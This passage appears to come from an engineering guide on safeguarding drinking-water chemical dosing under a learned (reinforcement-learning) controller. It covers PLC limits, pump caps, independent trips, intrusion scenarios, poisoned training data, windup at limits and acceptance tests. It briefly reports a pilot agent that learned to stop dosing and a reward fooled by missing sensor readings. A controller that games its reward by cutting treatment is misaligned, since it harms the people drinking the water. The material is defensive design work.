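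The plant should also send the controller the dose it actually applied. If the PLC reduces a request for 200 to 140 without reporting the change, a controller that records 200 will attribute the effect of 140 to 200.

#### Rate of change

A rate limit gives people time to notice a problem. If the example plant's setpoint could move by only 5 mg/L every five minutes, it would take 80 minutes to go from 60 to 140 mg/L. But a rate limit without a maximum only delays the harm. Starting from 100 mg/L, the setpoint would reach the harmful level of 255 mg/L in just over two and a half hours, which is less than one night shift.

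Programmers often write the limit per step, but the length of a step can change. Liu's agent could move the pump by 0.5 mL/min per step. The pump could go from zero to full output in one minute with three-second steps, but would need an hour with three-minute steps. Lengthening the step made the limit 60 times tighter, and shortening it again would undo that. If the PLC enforces a limit in mg/L per minute using its own clock, the limit doesn't depend on the step length.

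#### A limit that the agent could edit

The Drayton Valley pilot had a value in its control system for the maximum permitted dose and another for the dose setpoint. In the first version of Liu's experiment, a bug made the agent write to the maximum instead of the setpoint. The agent was still able to control the pump, because the system calculated the pump rate as

pump rate = 10 mL/min × setpoint ÷ maximum

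With a setpoint of 2 and a "maximum" of 10, the pump delivers 2 mL/min. An operator who lowered the "maximum" to be safe would increase the dose, to 5 mL/min at a value of 4 and to the pump's full 10 mL/min below 2.

The mistake did no harm at the pilot, and Liu reported it openly. At a working plant, the optimizer's account should be able to write only the requested setpoint. Someone should also test what each value labeled as a limit does.

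#### Fallback

The PLC can monitor a counter that the optimizer increases at every update. If the counter stops, the PLC ignores the optimizer and uses a default dose. This check has to be in the PLC because a crashed computer can't run its own fallback. The check won't catch an optimizer that keeps sending fresh but wrong numbers.

The default can be a fixed dose or the dose chosen in the latest jar test, and either may be wrong if the water has changed since. Holding the last setpoint is simpler, but if the controller was failing before it stopped, the plant would keep dosing at a setpoint that may be wrong. For the example plant, a flow-paced dose of 100 mg/L would be a reasonable default in ordinary water.

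The fallback also has to detect bad data. Liu's software sent a missing reading as zero, and the agent's program could not distinguish it from a real zero. For turbidity, zero means perfectly clear water, so a failed sensor would have looked like an excellent result. The later version ignored readings too far from the running average, to reduce noise. As Liu describes the rule, it would keep ignoring a real change for as long as the change lasted. If turbidity suddenly rose from 0.05 to 0.5 NTU and stayed there, the reward would still use 0.05. A plant should mark each reading as good, missing or suspect, and switch to the default dose if an essential reading stays missing or suspect for more than a few minutes.

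#### Operator override

An override is only useful if an operator notices a reason to use it. A drift of 1 mg/L an hour is hard to notice, so an alarm when the setpoint stays at one of its bounds would help. The plant should also decide whether the range limit still applies in manual mode. If the limit is in the optimizer, switching to manual removes it, and a mistyped setpoint can go straight to the PLC.

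Operators can use a hand switch at the pump to physically disconnect the PLC's signal even when they no longer trust the screen, because the switch, unlike an HMI button, does not send its signal over the same network as everything else.

### When someone takes over the device

Software limits catch many ordinary errors, but whether they also stop an intruder depends on which device the intruder controls.

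| Device the intruder controls | Limits in the optimizer | Limits in the HMI | Limits in the PLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Lost | Bypassed if the optimizer writes straight to the PLC | Hold, unless the optimizer can edit them |
| HMI | Bypassed, because the intruder can enter a dose by hand | Lost | Hold, unless the HMI can edit them |
| PLC | Bypassed | Bypassed | Lost |

The PLC is therefore the best place for a software limit, since every setpoint has to pass through it on the way to the pump. The limit is still not safe there, because attackers reached some utilities' PLCs directly in 2026. A second copy of the limit in the optimizer catches more mistakes but doesn't help in the case in the last row.

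A learned controller can also make the event in the first row more likely, because it gives another computer permission to change the dose. Liu's program could run on any computer with an internet connection and the right credentials. That suited a research team, but a drinking-water plant should run the controller on site or accept its setpoints only through a restricted, monitored connection.

A utility can test the PLC's limits in a few minutes with the chemical pump isolated. A technician logs in with the optimizer's account, requests a dose above the maximum, and then tries to raise the maximum. The PLC should refuse both. The technician should then repeat the test from an operator's account at the HMI, since some systems block these requests from the optimizer but accept them from the HMI.

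## Testing whether the physical limits hold under a learned controller

The example plant's pump delivers at most 80 L/h. At a water flow of 300 m³/h, this limits the dose to 204 mg/L, whether the controller is well trained, has a bug, or has been taken over by an intruder. A day tank that staff fill by hand and a trip with its own probe also limit dosing regardless of the controller, since the program controls neither.

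A learned controller can still weaken the plant's protection in at least five ways. It can cause harm with doses below the cap, use the same probe as the trip, hide changes from the staff, give the utility a reason to buy a larger pump, and behave badly when it reaches a limit.

### Forcing the maximum

The first test checks the cap itself. A technician closes the valve to the water main, sends the pump's discharge back to the day tank, and switches off the PLC's dose limits. The technician then uses the controller's own account to request 11,100 mg/L and times how long the pump takes to draw a liter from a calibration tube. An 80 L/h pump needs at least 45 seconds. A shorter time means the controller can make the pump deliver more than the calculation assumed. The test should include every pump the controller can start. Afterward, someone should switch the dose limits back on and check that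 they work.

The variable-speed drive is the most likely cause. Many newer drives are configured with a software tool, and anyone with the tool can change the top speed. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, suggest choosing a drive that technicians configure with small physical switches on its body, or replacing the drive with a plain motor starter where the process can tolerate a fixed speed.

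The test result is in liters per hour, but the dose also depends on the water flow, which some learned controllers adjust too. According to WaterWorld, the commercial product RLTune optimizes pumping as well as chemical dosing. If such a program slowed the example plant's water pumps from 300 to 150 m³/h to save electricity, the maximum dose would double to 408 mg/L and the pH could reach 11.6. The engineer should calculate the maximum dose at the lowest flow the controller can choose, which may be lower than any flow in the plant's records.

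### Harm below the cap

A steady caustic dose of 150 mg/L stays below the example plant's cap. In the usual water it gives a pH of about 10.0, right at the trip level, so the dose would continue for weeks if the probe read slightly low. In the mildest water considered earlier, the same dose gives a pH of about 10.9. Neither pH would normally burn anyone, but both would make chlorine much less effective against microbes.

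Other chemicals have slower versions of this problem. Janjua and colleagues note that too much coagulant can make the filters less efficient over months. Chlorine at 8 mg/L is far below the Massachusetts action level of 25 mg/L, but it also reacts with organic matter to form byproducts. *Disinfectant Control in Drinking Water Networks* (Elsherif, Taha and Abokifa, 2024) cites the CDC's concern that these byproducts may raise the risk of cancer and liver damage.

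A pump cap also does not prevent underdosing. The pilot-plant agent that learned to stop dosing would have passed the forced-maximum test.

An engineer can build a minimum disinfectant dose into the equipment. Suppose each of the example plant's four water pumps has a small fixed-speed hypochlorite pump wired to its motor starter. At 0.6 L/h of 12 percent solution, each adds about 1 mg/L of chlorine to its 75 m³/h of water. The learned controller runs a separate, adjustable pump that supplies the other 1 mg/L. Some chlorine therefore enters the water whenever it flows, whatever the controller commands. This design gives the plant four more pumps to maintain, and the minimum dose falls as the hypochlorite loses strength.

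The same arrangement needs more care with caustic, because adding a fixed 60 mg/L to the 204 mg/L from the four matched 20 L/h pumps gives 264 mg/L, which is above the harmful dose of 255 mg/L. The engineer would have to reduce each matched pump to about 14 L/h to bring the total back to roughly 204 mg/L. The trip must also be able to cut power to the fixed pumps, or they will keep feeding during an overdose.

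A fixed minimum works poorly for coagulant because a dose that is enough in January may be too little after a storm. A better safeguard is an independent turbidity meter that monitors the filtered water and closes the valve to the clearwell when the water turns cloudy. False readings from the meter will occasionally stop production.

To test the minimum, a technician has the controller request zero for each chemical, with the pumps discharging into a measuring cylinder, and checks that the fixed pumps still deliver their share. The technician then puts the residual analyzer's probe in chlorine-free water to see whether the low alarm sounds. To test the maximum, the technician can take the highest dose the software allows, assume it continues for a month, and ask a chemist what the water would be like. If the water would be unacceptable, the software maximum is too high, even though the pump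 cap is fine.

### One probe doing two jobs

Suppose the example plant's only pH probe sticks at 7.5 while the learned controller has a target of 8.3. The controller keeps adding caustic. If the software limits also fail, the dose climbs to 204 mg/L and the true pH to 10.6, and the trip does not activate because it reads 7.5 from the same probe.

An ordinary feedback controller would make the same mistake, but a learned one is more likely to share a probe with the trip, because its designers tend to give it every signal they can find. They may include the reading from a second probe that an engineer installed for the trip, just because it was in the plant's database. The PLC can record the trip's reading, but the controller should not use it.

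Real sensors give bad readings often enough to matter. Janjua and colleagues describe water collecting in sensor housings and dirt building up until readings become unreliable. After staff clean a sensor, its signal shifts and takes time to settle. If they clean the controller's probe and the trip's probe on different days, cleaning will not shift both signals at the same time.

Keeping the trip's probe separate from the controller requires a second probe and its upkeep, and may make the controller slightly less accurate, since it loses a source of data. To check the separation, a technician unplugs the trip's probe and watches the controller. If the commanded dose changes, the controller was using that probe. Next, with the pump discharging back to its tank, the technician puts the controller's probe in a pH 7 solution and the trip's probe in one above pH 10. The controller may command more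 caustic, but the pump must stop.

#### False data during training

A false reading does a different kind of damage while the program is learning. Studies of this are mostly mathematical. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (2023) examines a simple, well-understood class of controllers that learn from stored data, and warns that someone who alters the sensor data can leave the learner with a policy that is undesirable "or even catastrophic". *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for the same class about the cost signal, the counterpart of the reward. Water treatment is more complicated than either model, so the papers show that the problem exists, but not how large it would be at a plant.

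*Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) argues that chemical processes are already sensitive to false data because feedback control acts on readings in real time, and that data-driven control makes them more dependent on those readings.

A conventional controller works normally again once someone repairs the probe, but one that learns as it runs may keep what it learned from the bad readings. This can happen without an attack, because a fouled probe also gives bad readings. The utility should stop the learning whenever a reading is suspect and keep dated copies of the controller, so that staff can restore one from before the fault. Restoring a copy erases anything the controller learned after it was saved. A sensible test is to restore last month's copy and time how long it takes to get the plant back under control.

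None of this affects the pump, the day tank or a hardwired trip, because they don't learn.

### Changes nobody notices

At Oldsmar, an operator noticed a wrong number on a screen. Janjua and colleagues say that plants typically change the chemical dosing rate no more than once a day, so at most plants an unexpected change should stand out. If a controller adjusts the dose every five minutes, a change no longer stands out.

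When a learned controller varies the dose, operators would still notice a jump from 100 to 11,100 mg/L. But if the dose normally ranges from 85 to 120 mg/L, they are unlikely to question 130. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and eight partner agencies, 2025) advises caution with AI that directly influences control because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

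Suppose the example plant's controller raises the dose by 1 mg/L an hour, in five-minute steps of less than 0.1 mg/L. The pH alarm would sound after about 19 hours, at 119 mg/L, and the trip would act after about 49 hours, at 149 mg/L.

The day tank gives an earlier warning. In the first 24 hours of that drift, the plant would use about 113 liters more caustic solution than the usual 940 (12 percent). An operator who reads the tank's scale at every refill and compares use with the volume of water treated would probably question the increase. A computer can make the same comparison every hour, using a simple formula for the expected dose, and raise an alarm when actual use differs from the expected amount by more than, say, 15 percent for several hours. Staff will get false alarms on days when the controller correctly departs from the formula. CISA warns that too many false alarms distract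 operators and can lead to further mistakes.

The controller could also change the dose less often. Coagulant takes hours to have its full effect, so a controller that acted once an hour might keep much of the saving. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of hourly and more frequent control, and a vendor that sells its product on fine-grained control has little reason to.

The utility could also ask for a rule that people can read. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) proposes using learning to tune the recipes and simple controllers that chemical plants already use. At a water plant, that might be a table of coagulant doses for each range of turbidity and temperature, which the program revises once a month. An operator could see that 130 mg/L was not in the table. Such a rule may perform a little worse than an unrestricted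 controller, but it is probably the better choice for a small plant.

A utility can test how quickly its operators notice a dosing change without altering anyone's water. A trainer replays an ordinary week on a copy of the control screen, adds a slow drift to one dose, and measures how long the operator takes to question it. If the dose reaches the alarm level first, the plant is relying on its alarm to catch the drift.

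Operators may also lose their manual skills, which CISA lists among the risks of relying on AI. Lampe and Gold recommend regular drills in local manual operation. For dosing, the plant could turn the learned controller off for one shift a month and have operators run jar tests and set the pumps themselves, though it would give up the controller's savings for that shift.

### Pressure for a larger pump

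A controller that keeps reaching the cap will report it, and the report may correctly show that a larger pump would save money or improve the water on a few days a year. The manager who approves the purchase may not know that the cap was deliberate.

Learned controllers can require a wider dosing range even if they use no more chemical. Elsherif and colleagues mention that dramatic changes in injection are common in chlorine control. A plant that constantly adds 2 mg/L needs a pump that can deliver 2 mg/L, plus a margin. If a controller instead added 1 mg/L for 20 hours and 7 mg/L for four, the daily average would still be 2 mg/L, but the pump would have to be three and a half times as large.

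A learned controller could also allow the engineer to fit a smaller pump, because a controller that reacts sooner than operators can may need less chemical at the peak. Vendors' figures don't settle which effect is larger, because they give average savings and a pump has to meet the highest demand. A utility should ask for the highest hourly dose in a year under the old method and under the new one.

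Booster stations are a second way to cut the peak in disinfection. They inject smaller amounts of chlorine at several points in the pipe network instead of one large dose at the plant. *How Effective is Model Predictive Control in Real-Time Water Quality Regulation?* (Wang, Taha and Abokifa, 2020) describes a program that predicts how chlorine will spread and decay, then chooses each station's injection. The program worked well in simulation.

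But every booster needs its own cap. Suppose one serves a pipe that carries 10 m³/h by day and 1 m³/h at night. Adding 1 mg/L by day takes only 0.08 L/h of 12 percent hypochlorite. At night, the largest pump that stays below the action level is

25 g/m³ × 1 m³/h ÷ 120 g/L = 0.21 L/h

Even a 1 L/h pump could deliver 120 mg/L to the houses on that pipe. There may be no clearwell between the booster and the customers to dilute or delay the chemical, and the station is likely to be unstaffed and connected by the sort of modem that attackers exploited in 2026. Smaller doses at the plant make the whole system safer only if the boosters are limited as carefully.

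The remedy is mostly administrative. The utility records the pump's maximum as a safety figure, and nobody may raise it without recalculating the worst dose at the lowest flow. The person who approves the change should not be someone whose budget gains from it. The utility gives up some savings by following these rules. Before accepting a controller, it can have the vendor run the controller on a year of stored data twice, once with the present cap and once with the next smaller pump, and report the cost of each run. If the smaller pump adds almost nothing to the cost, the plant should fit it. After any pump change, the crew repeats the forced-maximum test.

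### Running into a limit

Engineers have known for decades that controllers can misbehave when equipment reaches its limit. Many conventional controllers add up the error over time and push harder the longer it lasts. As *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) explains, when the pump or valve is already at its maximum, the controller no longer has any effect but its running total keeps growing, which engineers call windup. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) describes how windup in robot joints leads to an overshoot and a long recovery.

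In the example plant, suppose the river turns so acidic for four hours that even the pump's maximum dose of 204 mg/L of caustic is too little. The controller raises its request by 5 mg/L every five minutes, from 100 to 340 mg/L. When the river recovers, the controller lowers its request at the same rate, but the pump stays at full output until the request falls below 204 mg/L, which takes about two and a quarter hours. During that time, water that needs 100 mg/L gets 204, even though the pump never exceeds its cap. The water's pH would reach 10.6 if the trip did not stop the feed at 10.

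According to *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021), the action that a neural network controller favors can also wind up as it approaches a limit. Conventional controllers usually correct this by feeding back the difference between what the controller requested and what the equipment did, so that the request stops climbing.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested a related idea on small drones, both in simulation and in flight. They used a safety filter, a program that replaces any dangerous command with the nearest safe one. A controller trained without the filter followed its path badly once the filter was on, because it kept trying to do things that the filter blocked. Training with the filter in place made the flight smoother. It also helped to penalize each correction:

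training reward = ordinary reward − α × (requested action − applied action)²

The weight α scales the penalty for a correction. If the controller requested 300 mg/L from a dosing pump capped at 204 mg/L, the penalty would be α × 96².

The penalty matters more for dosing than for drones. Without the penalty, a controller trained behind the cap learns that requesting 11,100 has the same effect as requesting 205, so training doesn't discourage either. If someone later fits a larger pump, a previously harmless request for 11,100 becomes an overdose. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that a controller can become dependent on its filter and perform poorly without it. But if α is too large, the controller may avoid high doses that the water needs.

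In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that training behind a limit need not make a controller worse at its job. Their proof assumes a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. An agent that trains and runs behind such a filter can, in the long run, do as well as the best safe controller. In simulated tests, their agents broke no safety rules and performed at least as well as agents without a filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), on competing robots, also treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and in operation, because the robot learns to avoid moves that the filter would override.

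A pump cap is far from a perfect filter. With its usual water, the example plant could safely deliver any dose below 255 mg/L at any flow. The 80 L/h pump blocks some safe doses by day, when it can deliver at most 204 mg/L, and allows dangerous ones at night, when it can reach 816 mg/L. The proof also assumes that neither the filter nor the process changes over time, but rivers change with the season. The proof's practical advice, to train the controller with the limits it will meet, still seems right.

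#### When the controller uses another chemical

When one pump reaches its cap, a program that controls several chemicals can change the dose of another. Alum, a common coagulant, is acidic. Each milligram uses up about as much alkali as 0.4 mg of sodium hydroxide supplies, so cutting alum by 25 mg/L raises the pH about as much as adding 10 mg/L of sodium hydroxide. A controller that had reached its sodium hydroxide cap and whose objective gave most weight to pH might cut the alum, and the water would turn cloudy even though no pump had exceeded its cap.

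Lampe and Gold point out that many industrial processes have several inputs and outputs that affect one another, which makes them harder to analyze. The simplest protection is a minimum for each chemical, held in the PLC. Giving each chemical its own controller also helps, though the plant then loses some of the benefit of coordinating the chemicals.

The acceptance test for both problems needs a rig in which the real PLC runs the real pumps into measuring vessels while a computer supplies the sensor readings. The engineer lowers the caustic cap to 90 mg/L, runs the controller for several hours on data from acidic water, and then restores the original cap and normal water data. The controller's requested caustic dose should level off soon after the pump reaches the cap and return to normal within a few minutes of the restoration. The dose of every other chemical should stay at or above its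 minimum. If the controller cannot pass, the vendor has to retrain it with the cap included, and again whenever the pump changes.

### What CISA and its partners advise

CISA's guidance is voluntary and covers all kinds of infrastructure. Agencies from seven countries wrote it, and it reached water utilities the next day through WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). Several of its recommendations apply directly to a dosing controller:

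- Keep a person in the loop where AI controls equipment, with safety thresholds or readings from other sensors as the points at which that person steps in.
- Decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Test first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside the live plant, and only then in production.
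- Log the AI's decisions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them from an operator's.
- Don't use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to make safety decisions.

The agencies allow virtual controllers in the early tests where physical effects don't need modeling. Testing a dosing cap means testing its physical effect, so a real pump has to move real liquid at some stage.

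CISA says that as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to detecting anomalies, meaning patterns that look unusual. That may suit a generator with hundreds of readings. For chemical dosing, anomaly detection is a useful addition to a fixed maximum but a poor replacement for it, because a fixed maximum is easier to test and still works when the river itself causes the unusual pattern.

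The guidance also gives no method for sizing failsafes, the part that matters most here. Its worked examples are about predicting when machines need maintenance, where a wrong prediction costs money. It tells operators to include failsafes, but a utility could follow every recommendation and still have a pump that can deliver a harmful dose.

### Where evidence is missing

Nobody seems to have published a test of a learned dosing controller against a pump cap, a day tank or an independent trip at a working drinking-water plant. There are no public figures on how often such controllers reach their limits, or on whether operators notice fewer bad doses once a program makes the dosing changes. The case for the five weak points therefore rests on arithmetic, on how dosing equipment works, and on experiments with drones and simulated robots.

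The published evidence is still far from that kind of test, as the most recent research from Drayton Valley shows. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used first a week and then a full year of records from the membrane pilot to choose settings for a learning program. The program only predicted sensor readings and took no action at the plant. The plant has no simulator, and the researchers gave safety as one reason for not experimenting on it directly.

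They built substitutes from the records instead. Two neural networks that imitated the plant tended to break down after 50 to 100 time steps, in data recorded once a second. Another method, which finds similar moments in the records and replays what followed, stayed realistic for much longer on one sensor but less so on others. Because it can only replay past events, it can't show what would follow a dose of 204 mg/L if the plant has never dosed that much, and a utility most needs to test that worst case.

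Work on chlorine is at a similar stage. Wang and colleagues and Elsherif and colleagues tested their methods on computer models of pipe networks. *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (Monsia, Francon and colleagues, 2025) reported preliminary results for the 2025 chlorination challenge. Commercial savings can also be forecasts. The chief executive of RL Core told WaterWorld that a simulation showed a new customer saving 15 or 20 percent on electricity, and that real data would follow in two months.

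A utility can test its own pumps without waiting for researchers. The forced-maximum test needs only a valve, a calibration tube and a stopwatch, and the controller's quality does not affect the result. The tests of staff attention and of behavior at the limit are harder to interpret, and a pass in one season may not hold in the next.

### Which layer stops which failure

The table assumes the example plant has adopted the earlier recommendations. Four 20 L/h caustic pumps, matched to four fixed-speed water pumps, cap the dose at 204 mg/L at any normal flow. The PLC keeps the setpoint between 60 and 140 mg/L, staff fill a 24-hour day tank by hand, and a trip with its own probe stops the feed at pH 10. The pump cap helps most against large overdoses but does not prevent underfeeding. The plant depends on software for that unless it has a fixed minimum feed or a low trip.

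| Failure | Software limit in the PLC | Pump cap | Day tank | Independent trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller requests 11,100 mg/L | Holds the dose at 140 mg/L | Holds it at 204 mg/L if the software fails | Runs dry after about 12 hours at full output | Stops the feed |
| Dose stays at 140 mg/L for days | No help | No help | Heavy use shows at refilling | No help, though the pH 9.5 alarm sounds |
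| Controller cuts a dose to zero | Holds the minimum | No help | Level barely falls, which staff may notice | Acts only if it has a low setting |
| Controller's probe reads too low | Holds the dose at 140 mg/L | Holds it at 204 mg/L if the software fails | Heavy use shows at refilling | Stops the feed, unless it shares the probe |
| Flow meter reads twice the true flow | No help | Holds the dose at 204 mg/L | Heavy use shows at refilling | Stops the feed |
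| Controller cuts one chemical to make up for another | Holds each minimum | No help | Unusual use shows at refilling | Acts only if it measures the effect, such as cloudiness |
| Someone lets the controller slow the water pumps | Holds the dose while flow pacing works | Rises above 204 mg/L | Limits the total | Stops the feed |
| Someone fits a larger pump | Holds the dose at 140 mg/L | Lost | Limits the total, but empties sooner | Stops the feed |
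| Intruder controls the PLC | Lost | Holds the dose at 204 mg/L | Limits the total | Stops the feed, if no network connection reaches it |
| Chemical siphons through a stopped pump | No help | No help | Limits the total | Stops it only with a valve on the chemical line |
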